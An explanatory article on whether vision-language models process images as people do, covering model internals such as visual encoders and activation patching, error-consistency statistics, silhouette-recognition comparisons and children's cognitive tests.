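# Do vision-language models reason over images the way people do? What errors and internal mechanisms show

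## How people and vision-language models answer a question about an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and produces text. If a user gives it a photograph of a kitchen table and asks "How many red cups stand left of the jug?", it can answer "three", as a person looking at the photograph would. Researchers often describe both answers in psychological terms, saying that the person or the model perceives the cups, recalls what a jug looks like, infers that a half-hidden shape is another cup, and decides on a number. Decades of experiments support using these words for people, although psychologists still argue over the details. It is an open question when the words describe what a VLM does and when they are only convenient names. The answer depends largely on how people and VLMs each get from the picture to "three".

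### The cups in a vision-language model

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical vision-language model into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that processes those numbers together with the text, and a mechanism that connects the two. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a family of open models with these three parts.

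Suppose the photograph measures 896 by 896 pixels. Qwen3-VL's encoder cuts it into a 56-by-56 grid of 3,136 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. One patch may cover part of a cup's rim, and another only tablecloth. The encoder converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for its row and column. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where each vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for the rim comes to reflect the cup around it. The connecting part, which the Qwen Team calls a merger, compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one image token. This photograph yields 784 image tokens, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a test of how well VLMs read long texts stored as images. Google's Gemma 3 starts with more patches, 4,096, but averages them down to 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language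 Models* (2026), so a small cup at the back of the table might get only one or two tokens.

The language model receives the image tokens and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. It too is a stack of layers, each with many attention heads, which are parallel units that move information from one token to another. It outputs a probability for every possible next token. To produce "three", the model has to bring the count from hundreds of image tokens to the last position in the sequence, where the answer begins.

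In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to trace a count along this path in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the previous Qwen generation. They made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of black dots, ran the model on one, and replaced some of its activations with those from the other. If the answer changed to the other picture's number, the replaced activations carried the count. Replacing activations at the image tokens changed the answer up to about layer 15 of 28. After that, their influence fell sharply and that of the last prompt token rose, peaking at layer 23. The correct number became the top candidate for the next token only in layers 27 and 28. About 5.5% of the attention heads had a marked effect on the answer.

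To judge whether something is left of the jug, a model needs information about position. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed the encoder's position code so that every patch carried the column number of its mirror image, without changing the pixels. Three models then answered 84.3% to 93.2% of left–right questions as if the picture had been flipped. The answer therefore depends on the encoder's position code. It is less clear how neatly the code holds direction, because any disturbance will reverse some answers when only two are possible, and shifting the code by half the grid also reversed most of them. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model changed at most 2.8% of the answers, although this was a weak test for the Qwen2.5-VL models.

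In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for the same information in the image tokens. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to identify an object's position in a row of three from its tokens. The probes were almost perfect, and they also worked on background tokens in a strip aligned with the object. Swapping the whole strips reliably changed the model's answer, but swapping only the objects' own tokens did not. In the kitchen table example, the information that a red cup is on the left is therefore probably stored partly in tokens that show only tablecloth.

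Studies disagree about the route from there to the answer. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, found that location information moved to the words in the question that name the two objects, then to the final token. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar path for most of its tasks. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct path, in which the meaning of the question reaches the end of the prompt first and certain attention heads then bring image information straight there. In Che and colleagues' study, information about the number of dots also bypassed the words of the question. Differences between models and tasks may explain the disagreement. The question about the red cups requires both a count and a relation, so we can only guess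 its route from simpler cases.

Some models also generate reasoning tokens, text they write before the final answer. Qwen3-VL has "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants. The non-thinking variant can output "three" straight away, while the thinking variant might first list the cups and their positions. Each token joins the sequence and can influence the next one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes that such text gives a model both extra information and extra computation. Reasoning tokens also let a model work through items one at a time. Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* describes one example, Molmo, which learned in training to count by pointing.

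The written steps may still be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on telling real faces from generated ones. The models cited the same kinds of cues as people do, but those cues correlated with the model's verdict rather than with whether the face was real.

### The cups in a person

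People find an object by its colour more easily than by its spatial relation to another object. They can find a red bar among green bars by taking in all the bars at once, according to earlier search experiments cited in *Are Categorical Spatial Relations Encoded by Shifting Visual Attention between Objects?* (Yuan, Uttal and Franconeri, 2016). The same line of experiments suggests that people judge relations such as "left of" serially, perhaps only one at a time. *Visual Attention during Spatial Language Comprehension* describes one such experiment, in which people searched for a pair of shapes among other pairs. When only the arrangement of the shapes set the target apart, search time grew in proportion to the number of other pairs.

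The difficulty is binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to the same object, and where. Detecting red, cup shapes and a jug shape isn't enough to tell which object is red or which is on the left. Ku and colleagues explain that parallel processing is fast, but objects that share features interfere with one another. Serial processing is slower but reduces this interference by isolating one object at a time. *Asymmetric Coding of Categorical Spatial Relations in Both Language and Vision* describes one account of how people judge "left of", in which a person attends to the jug, shifts attention to a cup, and registers the direction of the shift. The paper acknowledges that the visual system may use other mechanisms.

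Yuan and colleagues tested the account. In their first experiment, 19 students saw two coloured circles, one above the other, for a quarter of a second. The students also had to remember four consonants, which made it hard to put the arrangement into words. When their gaze began on neither circle, they were better at recalling the position of the circle their attention then moved to. They showed no such advantage in remembering which colours had appeared. When their gaze began on one of the circles, the results also fitted the account but left more room for other explanations.

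The next step is to work out how many there are. People can tell the number of objects accurately at a glance when there are only a handful, an ability psychologists call subitizing. For more, they have to estimate or count, and Trott observes that counting often means pointing at things and saying the numbers aloud or silently. The person at the kitchen table keeps a running total in working memory, draws on long-term memory for what a cup looks like, infers from a red curve behind the jug that another cup is there, and answers "three" or "four".

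In the models that Song and colleagues studied, the image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. The language model therefore processes the image tokens the same way whether the user asks about cups or curtains. In people, by contrast, the question guides attention while they are still looking at the image.

### Dividing a task and dividing a mind

Researchers use "cognitive decomposition" in two senses. The first is dividing a task into steps. For the cup question, the steps are finding the cups, keeping the red ones, locating the jug, keeping the cups to its left, and counting them. These steps follow from the meaning of the question, so researchers can list them without studying how a person or model answers it.

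Song and colleagues note that answering "Is X to the left or right of Y?" requires, in principle, the positions of two objects and a record of which one is the landmark. They therefore test models in two ways, by swapping the objects in the picture or their names in the question. Either swap should reverse the correct answer. The model LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.85% of the original questions about a set of photographs correctly. It got both the original and the changed version right in 81.03% of cases when the names were swapped, and in 78.31% when the objects were. If the changed questions are as hard as the originals, independent errors on the two versions would produce about 79% (0.8885 squared), which is close to the lower figure. A solver with a stable grasp of the relation should get both versions right or both wrong more often than it would if its errors were independent.

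The other sense divides the mind of whoever does the task into separate processes of perception, memory, inference and decision, each with its own limits. This claim about the solver needs experiments to support it. Yuan and colleagues' study, for example, used consonants to occupy verbal memory while leaving vision free.

Dividing a task into correct steps does not show that a solver follows them. Someone could answer the cup question in the order given above, or start at the jug and move left, counting red cups on the way. A network could map the picture to a number without ever representing the red cups as a group. A solver could also guess "three" because tables in photographs seldom hold more. All of these approaches may give the right answer. Sometimes the difference in procedure is visible from outside. On Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, Claude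 Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many calls to tools such as image inspection and code.

Even when a stage in a model corresponds to a step of the task, it may not work the way that step does in people. Both the person and the VLM get information about which cups are on the left. According to the attention-shift account, the person gets it by moving attention from object to object. The VLM's encoder supplies most of it for the whole picture at once.

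### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 describing any information-processing system at three levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarizes the computational level as the abstract problem the system solves and what the ideal solution looks like. The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes that approximate this solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realization.

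| Level | Question | The cups, for a person | The cups, for a VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem? | How many red cups stand left of the jug | The same, as far as the user is concerned |
| Algorithmic | By what procedure? | Colours in parallel, shifts of attention between objects, a running count | Position spread over image tokens, information passed between tokens, perhaps written steps |
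| Implementation | In what physical parts? | Neurons | Artificial units and weights, running on chips |

The claim that a model answers "in the way humans do" concerns the algorithmic level. Requiring a match at the implementation level would be too strict, since nobody expects chips to resemble neurons and different systems can carry out the same procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a sorting procedure that can be carried out by Python code on a laptop, C++ on a PC or a person with index cards. Every solver that gets the answer right matches people at the computational level, so that standard is too lenient. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports the same point from a debate about language models and human sentence processing, where commentators stressed that a match in behaviour at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions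 about the levels below.

The shared problem in the table's first row also needs qualifying. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and Ku and colleagues show that this can affect their answers on unrelated tasks. GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. Ku and colleagues also point out that algorithm and implementation are harder to separate in neural networks. For instance, activation patching acts on the implementation, but researchers use it to draw conclusions about the algorithm.

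Human-like computation reaches its answers by steps that correspond to those people go through, so it responds to new manipulations as people do. Cognitive scientists call this strong equivalence. A VLM would be a candidate if it needed more effort for each extra cup whose side it had to check, and if that extra effort disappeared when colour alone identified the right cups. Human-labelled computation has parts or steps with names from psychology, but there is no evidence that they work as the named processes do. For example, Che and colleagues call two attention heads "awareness heads" because their output reflects whether objects are present and how hard the count is. The measurement supports that description of the output, but not the claim that the heads work as awareness does.

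Psychologists have long inferred procedures from behaviour, and one of their main tools is the error pattern, meaning which items an observer gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. Two observers might each fail on ten of a hundred questions about how many cups are in an image. If one answers too low because it misses cups behind the jug, and the other answers too high because it counts red bowls as cups, they have the same accuracy but probably use different procedures. People also make errors because their attention is limited, such as overlooking a gorilla in the room while they attend to something else. According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), computer vision would not make that mistake. A statistic called error consistency measures how much more often two observers fail on the same items than their accuracies predict.

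### Why accuracy no longer settles the question

Until recently, accuracy alone was enough to tell models from people. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, an early systematic comparison, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) gave five models psychology tasks on physical stability, cause and effect, and other agents' goals and preferences. No model matched people in any of the three domains. People correctly judged whether a tower of blocks was stable in 65.6% of cases, while the best models were barely above chance. GPT-4V's answers accounted for 6.6% of the variance in people's stability judgements, compared with 35.4% for the relation between individual people and the human average. The researchers answered "No", or at best "Not quite", to the question of whether anyone had built machines that think like people.

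By late 2026, leading models match or exceed people on many visual tests but fall well short on others. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), all six frontier models reached or passed the human score on visual problems that involve mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra reached the human level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning with a score of 96.0. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether an observer can assemble local cues into a whole. On the 60 pictures that both people and three VLMs attempted, people recognized 66.67% and no model averaged above 30%. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people scored 93.3% on a task about the distribution of colours, while the best models scored 6% to 7%. On another task, a model scored 26.7 points higher than people. Across all 13 tasks, the paper found no detectable association between human and model accuracy.

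Human scores on visual question answering tests depend on how people view the images. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on these tests and found that about half gave no human baseline and very few described the viewing conditions. In its own experiments, changing those conditions moved human accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, enough to determine whether some models scored above or below people.

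## Object recognition: do models fail on the same images as people?

In a standard test of object recognition, people and models see the same pictures, often distorted, and assign each to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or chair. Researchers can then compare their errors image by image. Many of the models tested are image classifiers or visual encoders, which produce no text, rather than VLMs. Their results are still relevant to VLMs because a VLM depends on what its encoder extracts from the picture.

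### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* to measure whether two observers fail on the same images. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. Error consistency takes into account only whether each choice was right, not which category the observer chose.

The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would arise by chance. If the observers have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share pq of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected agreement is the sum of the two. Error consistency is then

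κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 if the two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose a person and a model each look at 100 images and get 80 right. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. Only the person is right on another 10, and only the model is right on the last 10. The observed agreement is 0.80. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and both would be wrong on about four images instead of 10. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

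People do not reach a kappa of 1 with one another either. Their average agreement, the human ceiling, depends on the images. It was 0.33 and 0.49 in two of the experiments described below. A model with a kappa of 0.4 might therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with one another.

### What unequal accuracy does to kappa

Kappa still depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for chance. Suppose the person still gets 80 images right but the model now gets 95. Their errors overlap most if the person also gets all five of the model's missed images wrong. They then agree on 85 images, the expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35. This is lower than the kappa in the first example, even though half of that model's errors were on images the person got right.

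Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a model that makes no errors has a kappa of exactly zero with any person who makes some. A low kappa for a very accurate model may therefore reflect only its high accuracy.

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) showed that if two observers' accuracies differ by d, kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). For a difference of 15 points, this limit is 0.71, but two observers can reach it only if their accuracies lie on either side of 50%. When both accuracies are high, the true limit is much lower, as the 95% model shows.

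Klein and colleagues also gave a more intuitive interpretation of kappa, as the probability that the second observer copies the first one's outcome on each image, right or wrong. When not copying, the second observer answers independently with the same accuracy. In the first example, an observer who copied 37.5% of the time would produce the 70 shared successes and 10 shared failures. The copying only describes the statistics, because pictures too dark to make out could produce the same agreement between observers who work in entirely different ways.

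This reading holds only when the accuracies match. When they differ, kappa is the copying probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. The 95% model can have copied at most a quarter of the 80% person's outcomes, because it reproduces only 5 of the person's 20 errors. The factor in this case is 1.39, so kappa is again 0.35. If people get exactly half of the images right, the factor is 1 whatever the model's accuracy, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that meet this condition.

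### How many images a comparison needs

Kappa is also noisy, because it depends heavily on the few images that the observers get wrong. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5. At 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in a large 2021 comparison. The intervals were even wider for observers whose accuracy was close to perfect or to chance.

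Klein and colleagues then reanalysed the 2021 Model-vs-Human benchmark, which covers 52 models and 17 kinds of distortion, usually with four to six people for each distortion. Earlier reports had ranked the models by kappa without confidence intervals. Once these were added, every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how well they match brain and behavioural data, one model led on error consistency, but any of the other top ten could have been second. Many published differences between models are therefore not statistically significant. Even with the intervals, people agreed with one another more than the models agreed with people.

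For new experiments, they suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. The 75% target is a compromise with their other advice, since people who fail on half of the images may lose motivation.

### Whether the wrong answers match

Two systems might fail on the same pictures of bears, one calling them cats and the other calling them books. The two systems would count as identical under error consistency. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for two further measures.

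Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers chose the same wrong label on the images they both got wrong, again corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa. Suppose the person and the model in the first example chose the same label on six of their ten shared errors, when their general preferences among labels would have produced two matches by chance. Misclassification agreement would be (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Xu and colleagues compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be misleading. The measure's drawback is its small sample, which in this case is ten images out of a hundred.

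Class-level error divergence compares the observers' errors one category at a time. For images of bears, for example, it takes the proportions of each observer's errors that went to "cat", "dog" and so on, and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of proportions are. It then averages over categories, giving more weight to those with more errors. A value of zero means the proportions are identical. The observers need not have seen the same images, so researchers can apply the measure to old data for which only summary tables remain, but it cannot show whether the observers failed on the same images.

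The measures often give conflicting results. Xu and colleagues compared many pairs of observers and found high error consistency with low misclassification agreement mostly on badly degraded images, where both observers were often wrong. They found low error consistency with high misclassification agreement mostly where both observers were accurate. Person-model pairs were generally the least alike on all three measures, and some model-model pairs were the most alike.

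### The 2020 result and the case against it

Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to 16 convolutional networks, then the dominant type of image classifier, and to CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Ten people had seen each picture for a fifth of a second. The hardest pictures for the networks were "cue-conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

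On these images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.066 between people and CORnet-S. The two networks agreed closely with each other, at 0.711. In another experiment, two networks with quite different designs reached 0.793. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were very likely using different strategies, and that the networks all used similar ones.

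Kappa supports the first half of that conclusion less than it seems to. People named the shape in 77.5% of the cue-conflict images on average, and ResNet-50 did so in 18%. If the shape counts as the correct answer, as it does in the paper's table of accuracies, kappa between two observers with these accuracies cannot exceed about 0.12. ResNet-50's kappa with people was more than half of that maximum. The 18% is better evidence for a different strategy, because the network mostly went by texture where people went by shape. Consistent with this, a network whose training had made it rely on shape had a kappa of 0.195 with people.

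Qian and colleagues raised the same objection about accuracy using another set of images from the study, which showed only the edges of objects. They also questioned the high agreement between networks. The networks had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 narrow categories, and Geirhos and colleagues had averaged their probabilities to get the 16 broad ones. This biased the networks towards some of the 16 in similar ways, which inflated their agreement. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to read the 16 categories from each network's activations, the networks became more accurate and agreed much less.

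Their alternative, decision variable correlation, compares observers' internal activity instead of scoring their answers as right or wrong. For two categories, say cars and chairs, it finds the direction in an observer's internal activity that best separates them. Each picture's position along that direction is its decision variable, roughly how car-like the picture is to that observer. The measure is the correlation between two observers' decision variables over pictures of the same category, corrected for noise in the recordings. Two observers can have a high correlation even if one says "car" far more readily than the other.

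Qian and colleagues applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures. The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. It averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on the same standard dataset, and was lower for the networks that classified photographs more accurately. It averaged 0.24 between the monkeys and networks trained on larger datasets.

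These figures put the networks closer to the animals than the 2020 kappas suggested, but a clear gap remains. Kappa calculated from the same recordings also shows a gap, at 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between monkeys and networks. Even 0.29 may overstate the networks' similarity to the monkeys, since the raw pixels of the pictures correlated with the two monkeys at 0.15 and 0.20. The study's main weakness is that it compares networks with the neural activity of two monkeys, not with people's choices. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers do not have for most leading VLMs.

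### Distortions sorted by how hard people find them

By 2025 the accuracy gap that had complicated the early comparisons was largely gone. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made six new distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, that were unlikely to occur in the web images modern models learn from. They tested 58 models and collected 11,400 trials from 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people did better than every model on the strongest version of one. Kappa between people and models still ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues inferred that the best models use strategies that people do not, probably including cues from background pixels.

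A "level 3" blur and a "level 3" loss of contrast may not be equally hard, which complicates all such comparisons. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted distortions by their effect on people. Using the Model-vs-Human data, they calculated how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy relative to undistorted pictures, in units of the normal variation on those pictures. The distortions fell into four groups: reference (little or no effect), near, far and extreme. The researchers excluded the extreme group because people were at chance there, which left no human pattern for a model to match.

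People's errors changed with difficulty. Under near distortions, they tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the pictures were misleading. Under far distortions, their errors became more individual. When the contrast was very low, they agreed closely on which pictures they could recognize but very little on what to call the others. Comparing errors across distortions using class-level error divergence showed that people's errors depended more on how hard a distortion was than on its type.

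The 31 models fell into three families. Two were image classifiers, one made up of convolutional networks and the other of vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. The researchers call the third family vision-language models, but most of its models are versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP does not write answers, although some VLMs use it as their visual encoder.

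Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement for each model and divided the result by the agreement among people. Under near distortions, the CLIP family and the convolutional networks were closer to people than the vision transformers were. Under far distortions, the vision transformers matched the CLIP family, and the convolutional networks were further from people than either. The CLIP family was thus the most consistently aligned with people, but no model came near the level of agreement among people.

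Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from language may steer these models towards human-like confusions. A simpler explanation is that CLIP stays more accurate on degraded images because it learned from web images, many of which are blurred or noisy. Qian and colleagues point out that this greater accuracy alone can raise kappa, by bringing a model's accuracy closer to that of people. Sorting distortions by how hard people find them controls for human accuracy but not model accuracy, so it does not rule out this explanation.

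### Forty-five models on 80 silhouettes

Athreya and Malladi (2026) provide the most direct evidence on current VLMs in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 models on black silhouettes from the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues had analysed. A silhouette has no texture or interior detail, so an observer has to recognize the object by its outline.

Athreya and Malladi tested the models on 80 of the 160 original silhouettes, five from each of the 16 categories. Thirty of the models were VLMs: seven small open ones and 23 commercial ones, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They received each picture with the list of categories and answered in text. The other 15 were visual encoders, which cannot answer in text, so the researchers used the remaining 80 silhouettes to work out how each encoder represented a typical member of each category. They then assigned each test picture to the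 category with the nearest representation.

The ten people recognized 71.9% of the 80 pictures. The human ceiling, the average kappa over all 45 pairs of people, was 0.489. The researchers compared each model's successes and failures with the share of people who recognized each picture. This form of kappa measures whether a model tends to fail on the pictures that many people fail on.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Of these, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro also reached the human ceiling for kappa. The other 30 fell short, with a median kappa at 78% of the ceiling. Accuracy poorly predicted how human-like a model's errors were. The encoder SigLIP was more accurate than the encoder CLIP (83.8% against 75.0%) but had a lower kappa (0.365 against 0.453). Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 but had little more than half its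 kappa.

| Observer | Silhouettes correct | Kappa with people | Same odd colour as people | Same odd object as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 71.9% | 0.489 (ceiling) | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 54.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 73.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 76.7% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 | 70.8% | 48.8% |
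| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6% | 0.292 | 71.4% | 54.6% |
| CLIP (encoder) | 75.0% | 0.453 | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 83.8% | 0.365 | 51.7% | 45.6% |
| Best score by guessing | 6% | 0 | 35% | 39% |

High accuracy did not force kappa down in this test, unlike in the earlier example of the 95% model. GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest accuracy of all 45 models and still reached the ceiling, although the researchers excluded six pictures for which it gave no usable answer. The four leading models' wrong answers may also have resembled people's. Each of the four gave the most common human answer more often than the correct one, which only two other models did. The difference was only one to three pictures for each of the four, so this is weak evidence.

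The test also supports Qian and colleagues' point about how researchers read out a network's answers. In the 2020 study, a ResNet-50 recognized 54% of all the silhouettes. In Athreya and Malladi's test, a ResNet-50 recognized 73.8% of the half it was tested on, slightly more than the people did, and its kappa with them was 0.315.

### What 80 images can support

By Klein and colleagues' standard, 80 images are very few. If the width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, an interval that is 0.2 wide at 400 trials would be about 0.45 wide at 80. The real intervals are probably narrower, because the comparison is with ten people together rather than one, but the test still cannot rank the leading models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human ceiling, and Athreya and Malladi describe its result as parity with people, not superiority.

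The count of four models above the ceiling is just as uncertain. Five more had kappas within 0.03 of the ceiling, so a different set of 80 silhouettes could easily have put two or eight models above it. The count of 34 is also uncertain. It includes SmolVLM-2B, which scored 72.2% against people's 71.9%, and only about a dozen of the 34 have confidence intervals entirely above the human figure.

The ceiling is an average over people who differed a great deal, with kappa between pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi also compared each person with the average of the other nine, the closest equivalent to how they scored the models. The results ranged from 0.313 for the least typical person to 0.616 for the most typical. Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.589, is within that range, as are 27 of the 30 models that beat people on accuracy but missed the ceiling. Those 27 models made errors that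 were less typical than the average person's but at least as typical as the least typical person's.

Accuracy and kappa were only loosely related (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.38). This finding is more reliable because it draws on all 45 models, though noise will have weakened the correlation somewhat. The models were also all tested on the same 80 pictures and compared with the same ten people, so any peculiarity of the sample affects every comparison.

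The people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second, and some of their errors may come from that limit, which the models did not have. "More accurate than people" here therefore means more accurate than people who had only a brief look, and the errors that the best models share with people are ones people made under that limit.

### Why the ranking changes with the task

Athreya and Malladi gave the models three other tasks, and the most human-like models were different each time. The models had to pick which of three coloured marks was least like the other two, do the same with photographs of three objects, and count the colours in a scatterplot. Correlations between the human-likeness rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

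In the table above, GPT-5.4 was second on silhouettes, but when picking the odd object it agreed with people no more often than a model that always picks the same position. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest kappa on silhouettes of any commercial model, but was second only to GPT-5.5 at picking the same odd object as people.

This is partly because the tasks require different information. Recognizing a silhouette requires shape, while picking the odd object out often depends on knowing what the objects are for or what kind of thing they are. Training seems to influence which of these a system captures. The best results on colour came from encoders trained on images alone, while encoders trained on images with captions did better with objects.

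The tasks also measure human-likeness in different ways. A silhouette has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what people say, so a model's accuracy can differ from its agreement with people. In the odd-one-out tasks, the human choice is the correct answer, so accuracy and agreement are the same. The scatterplot task had no individual human answers, and its score is how often the model got the number of colours right on 40 pictures.

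How a model has to answer can affect its score as much as what it perceives. To get an encoder's choice of the odd object, researchers calculate which of three separate pictures is least similar to the others. A VLM has to read a single image containing three numbered pictures and write a number. All seven open VLMs did no better than guessing on the objects. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, matched people on 32.2% of the object sets, while the CLIP encoder in the test matched them on 49.8%. On silhouettes, LLaVA-1.5 had a kappa of 0.452, the highest of the open VLMs and almost identical to CLIP's. Its low score on objects may therefore reflect how it compares pictures and reports a choice, rather than what its encoder extracts from them.

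## Children's tests and chart-reading tests: which items are hard and which wrong answers are chosen

Athreya and Malladi used silhouettes that all posed the same kind of problem, and they scored each answer only as right or wrong. A test written for schoolchildren mixes easy and hard problems, and some of its wrong answers are more tempting than others. Researchers can therefore test whether the problems that are hard for people are also hard for a model, and whether the model chooses the same wrong answers.

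### Six tests for children

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs six multiple-choice tests from LEVANTE, an international project on how children learn. The human data are 309,108 responses from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany.

In the vocabulary test, children match a word to one of four pictures, and in the sentence test they do the same with a sentence. The mathematics test ranges from recognizing numbers to fractions. In the matrix reasoning test, children see a three-by-three grid of images with one missing and pick the image that completes the pattern. In the theory of mind test, they answer questions about what the characters in a story believe or feel. In the mental rotation test, they decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image.

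The 22 models ranged from a version of SmolVLM 2 with 256 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) to GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options shuffled. Larger models were generally more accurate. Models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics but poorly on matrix reasoning, and all were close to chance on mental rotation.

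Tan and colleagues compared models with children on which of the six tests are hard, which items within a test are hard, and how often each answer to an item is chosen.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

The tests gave harder questions to children who were doing well, so the children did not all see the same questions. If half of the children who saw a fraction question got it right, and so did half of those who saw a counting question, the fraction question could still be much harder, because only the more able children saw it.

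An item-response model deals with this by placing children and items on one scale. Each child has an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ, and the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference:

P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the child's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for the recorded answers. Tan and colleagues also added a floor for guessing. On a question with four options, the floor is 25%, which raises the 50% chance to 62.5%. For mental rotation, they also let items differ in how sharply they separate more able children from less able ones.

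The fitted model also predicts how each child would have done on items that child never saw. Tan and colleagues used these predictions to get an average human accuracy for each test that does not depend on which children got which questions.

### Which tests and items are hard

Across the six tests, the accuracies of models and children were positively correlated, and larger and more accurate models matched the children's order of difficulty more closely. But even the commercial models correlated with the children significantly less than random halves of the children correlated with each other. The gap seems to come mainly from vocabulary, where the models did very well, and mental rotation, where they did very badly. A correlation over only six tests is sensitive to one or two such results.

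Within each test, a model's accuracy on an item usually had a small positive correlation with how easy children found it, and this correlation was slightly higher for larger models. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in this comparison right, so their accuracy didn't vary and no correlation could be calculated. Error consistency is also uninformative for an observer who makes no errors.

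Some kinds of item were hard for one group and easy for the other. Relative to each group's average in mathematics, children did better than the models on addition and much worse on multiplication and fractions. The models did worst at counting objects in a picture. This may be because children learn addition years before fractions, whereas a language model is trained on plenty of text about both and has trouble mainly when it has to get the numbers from an image.

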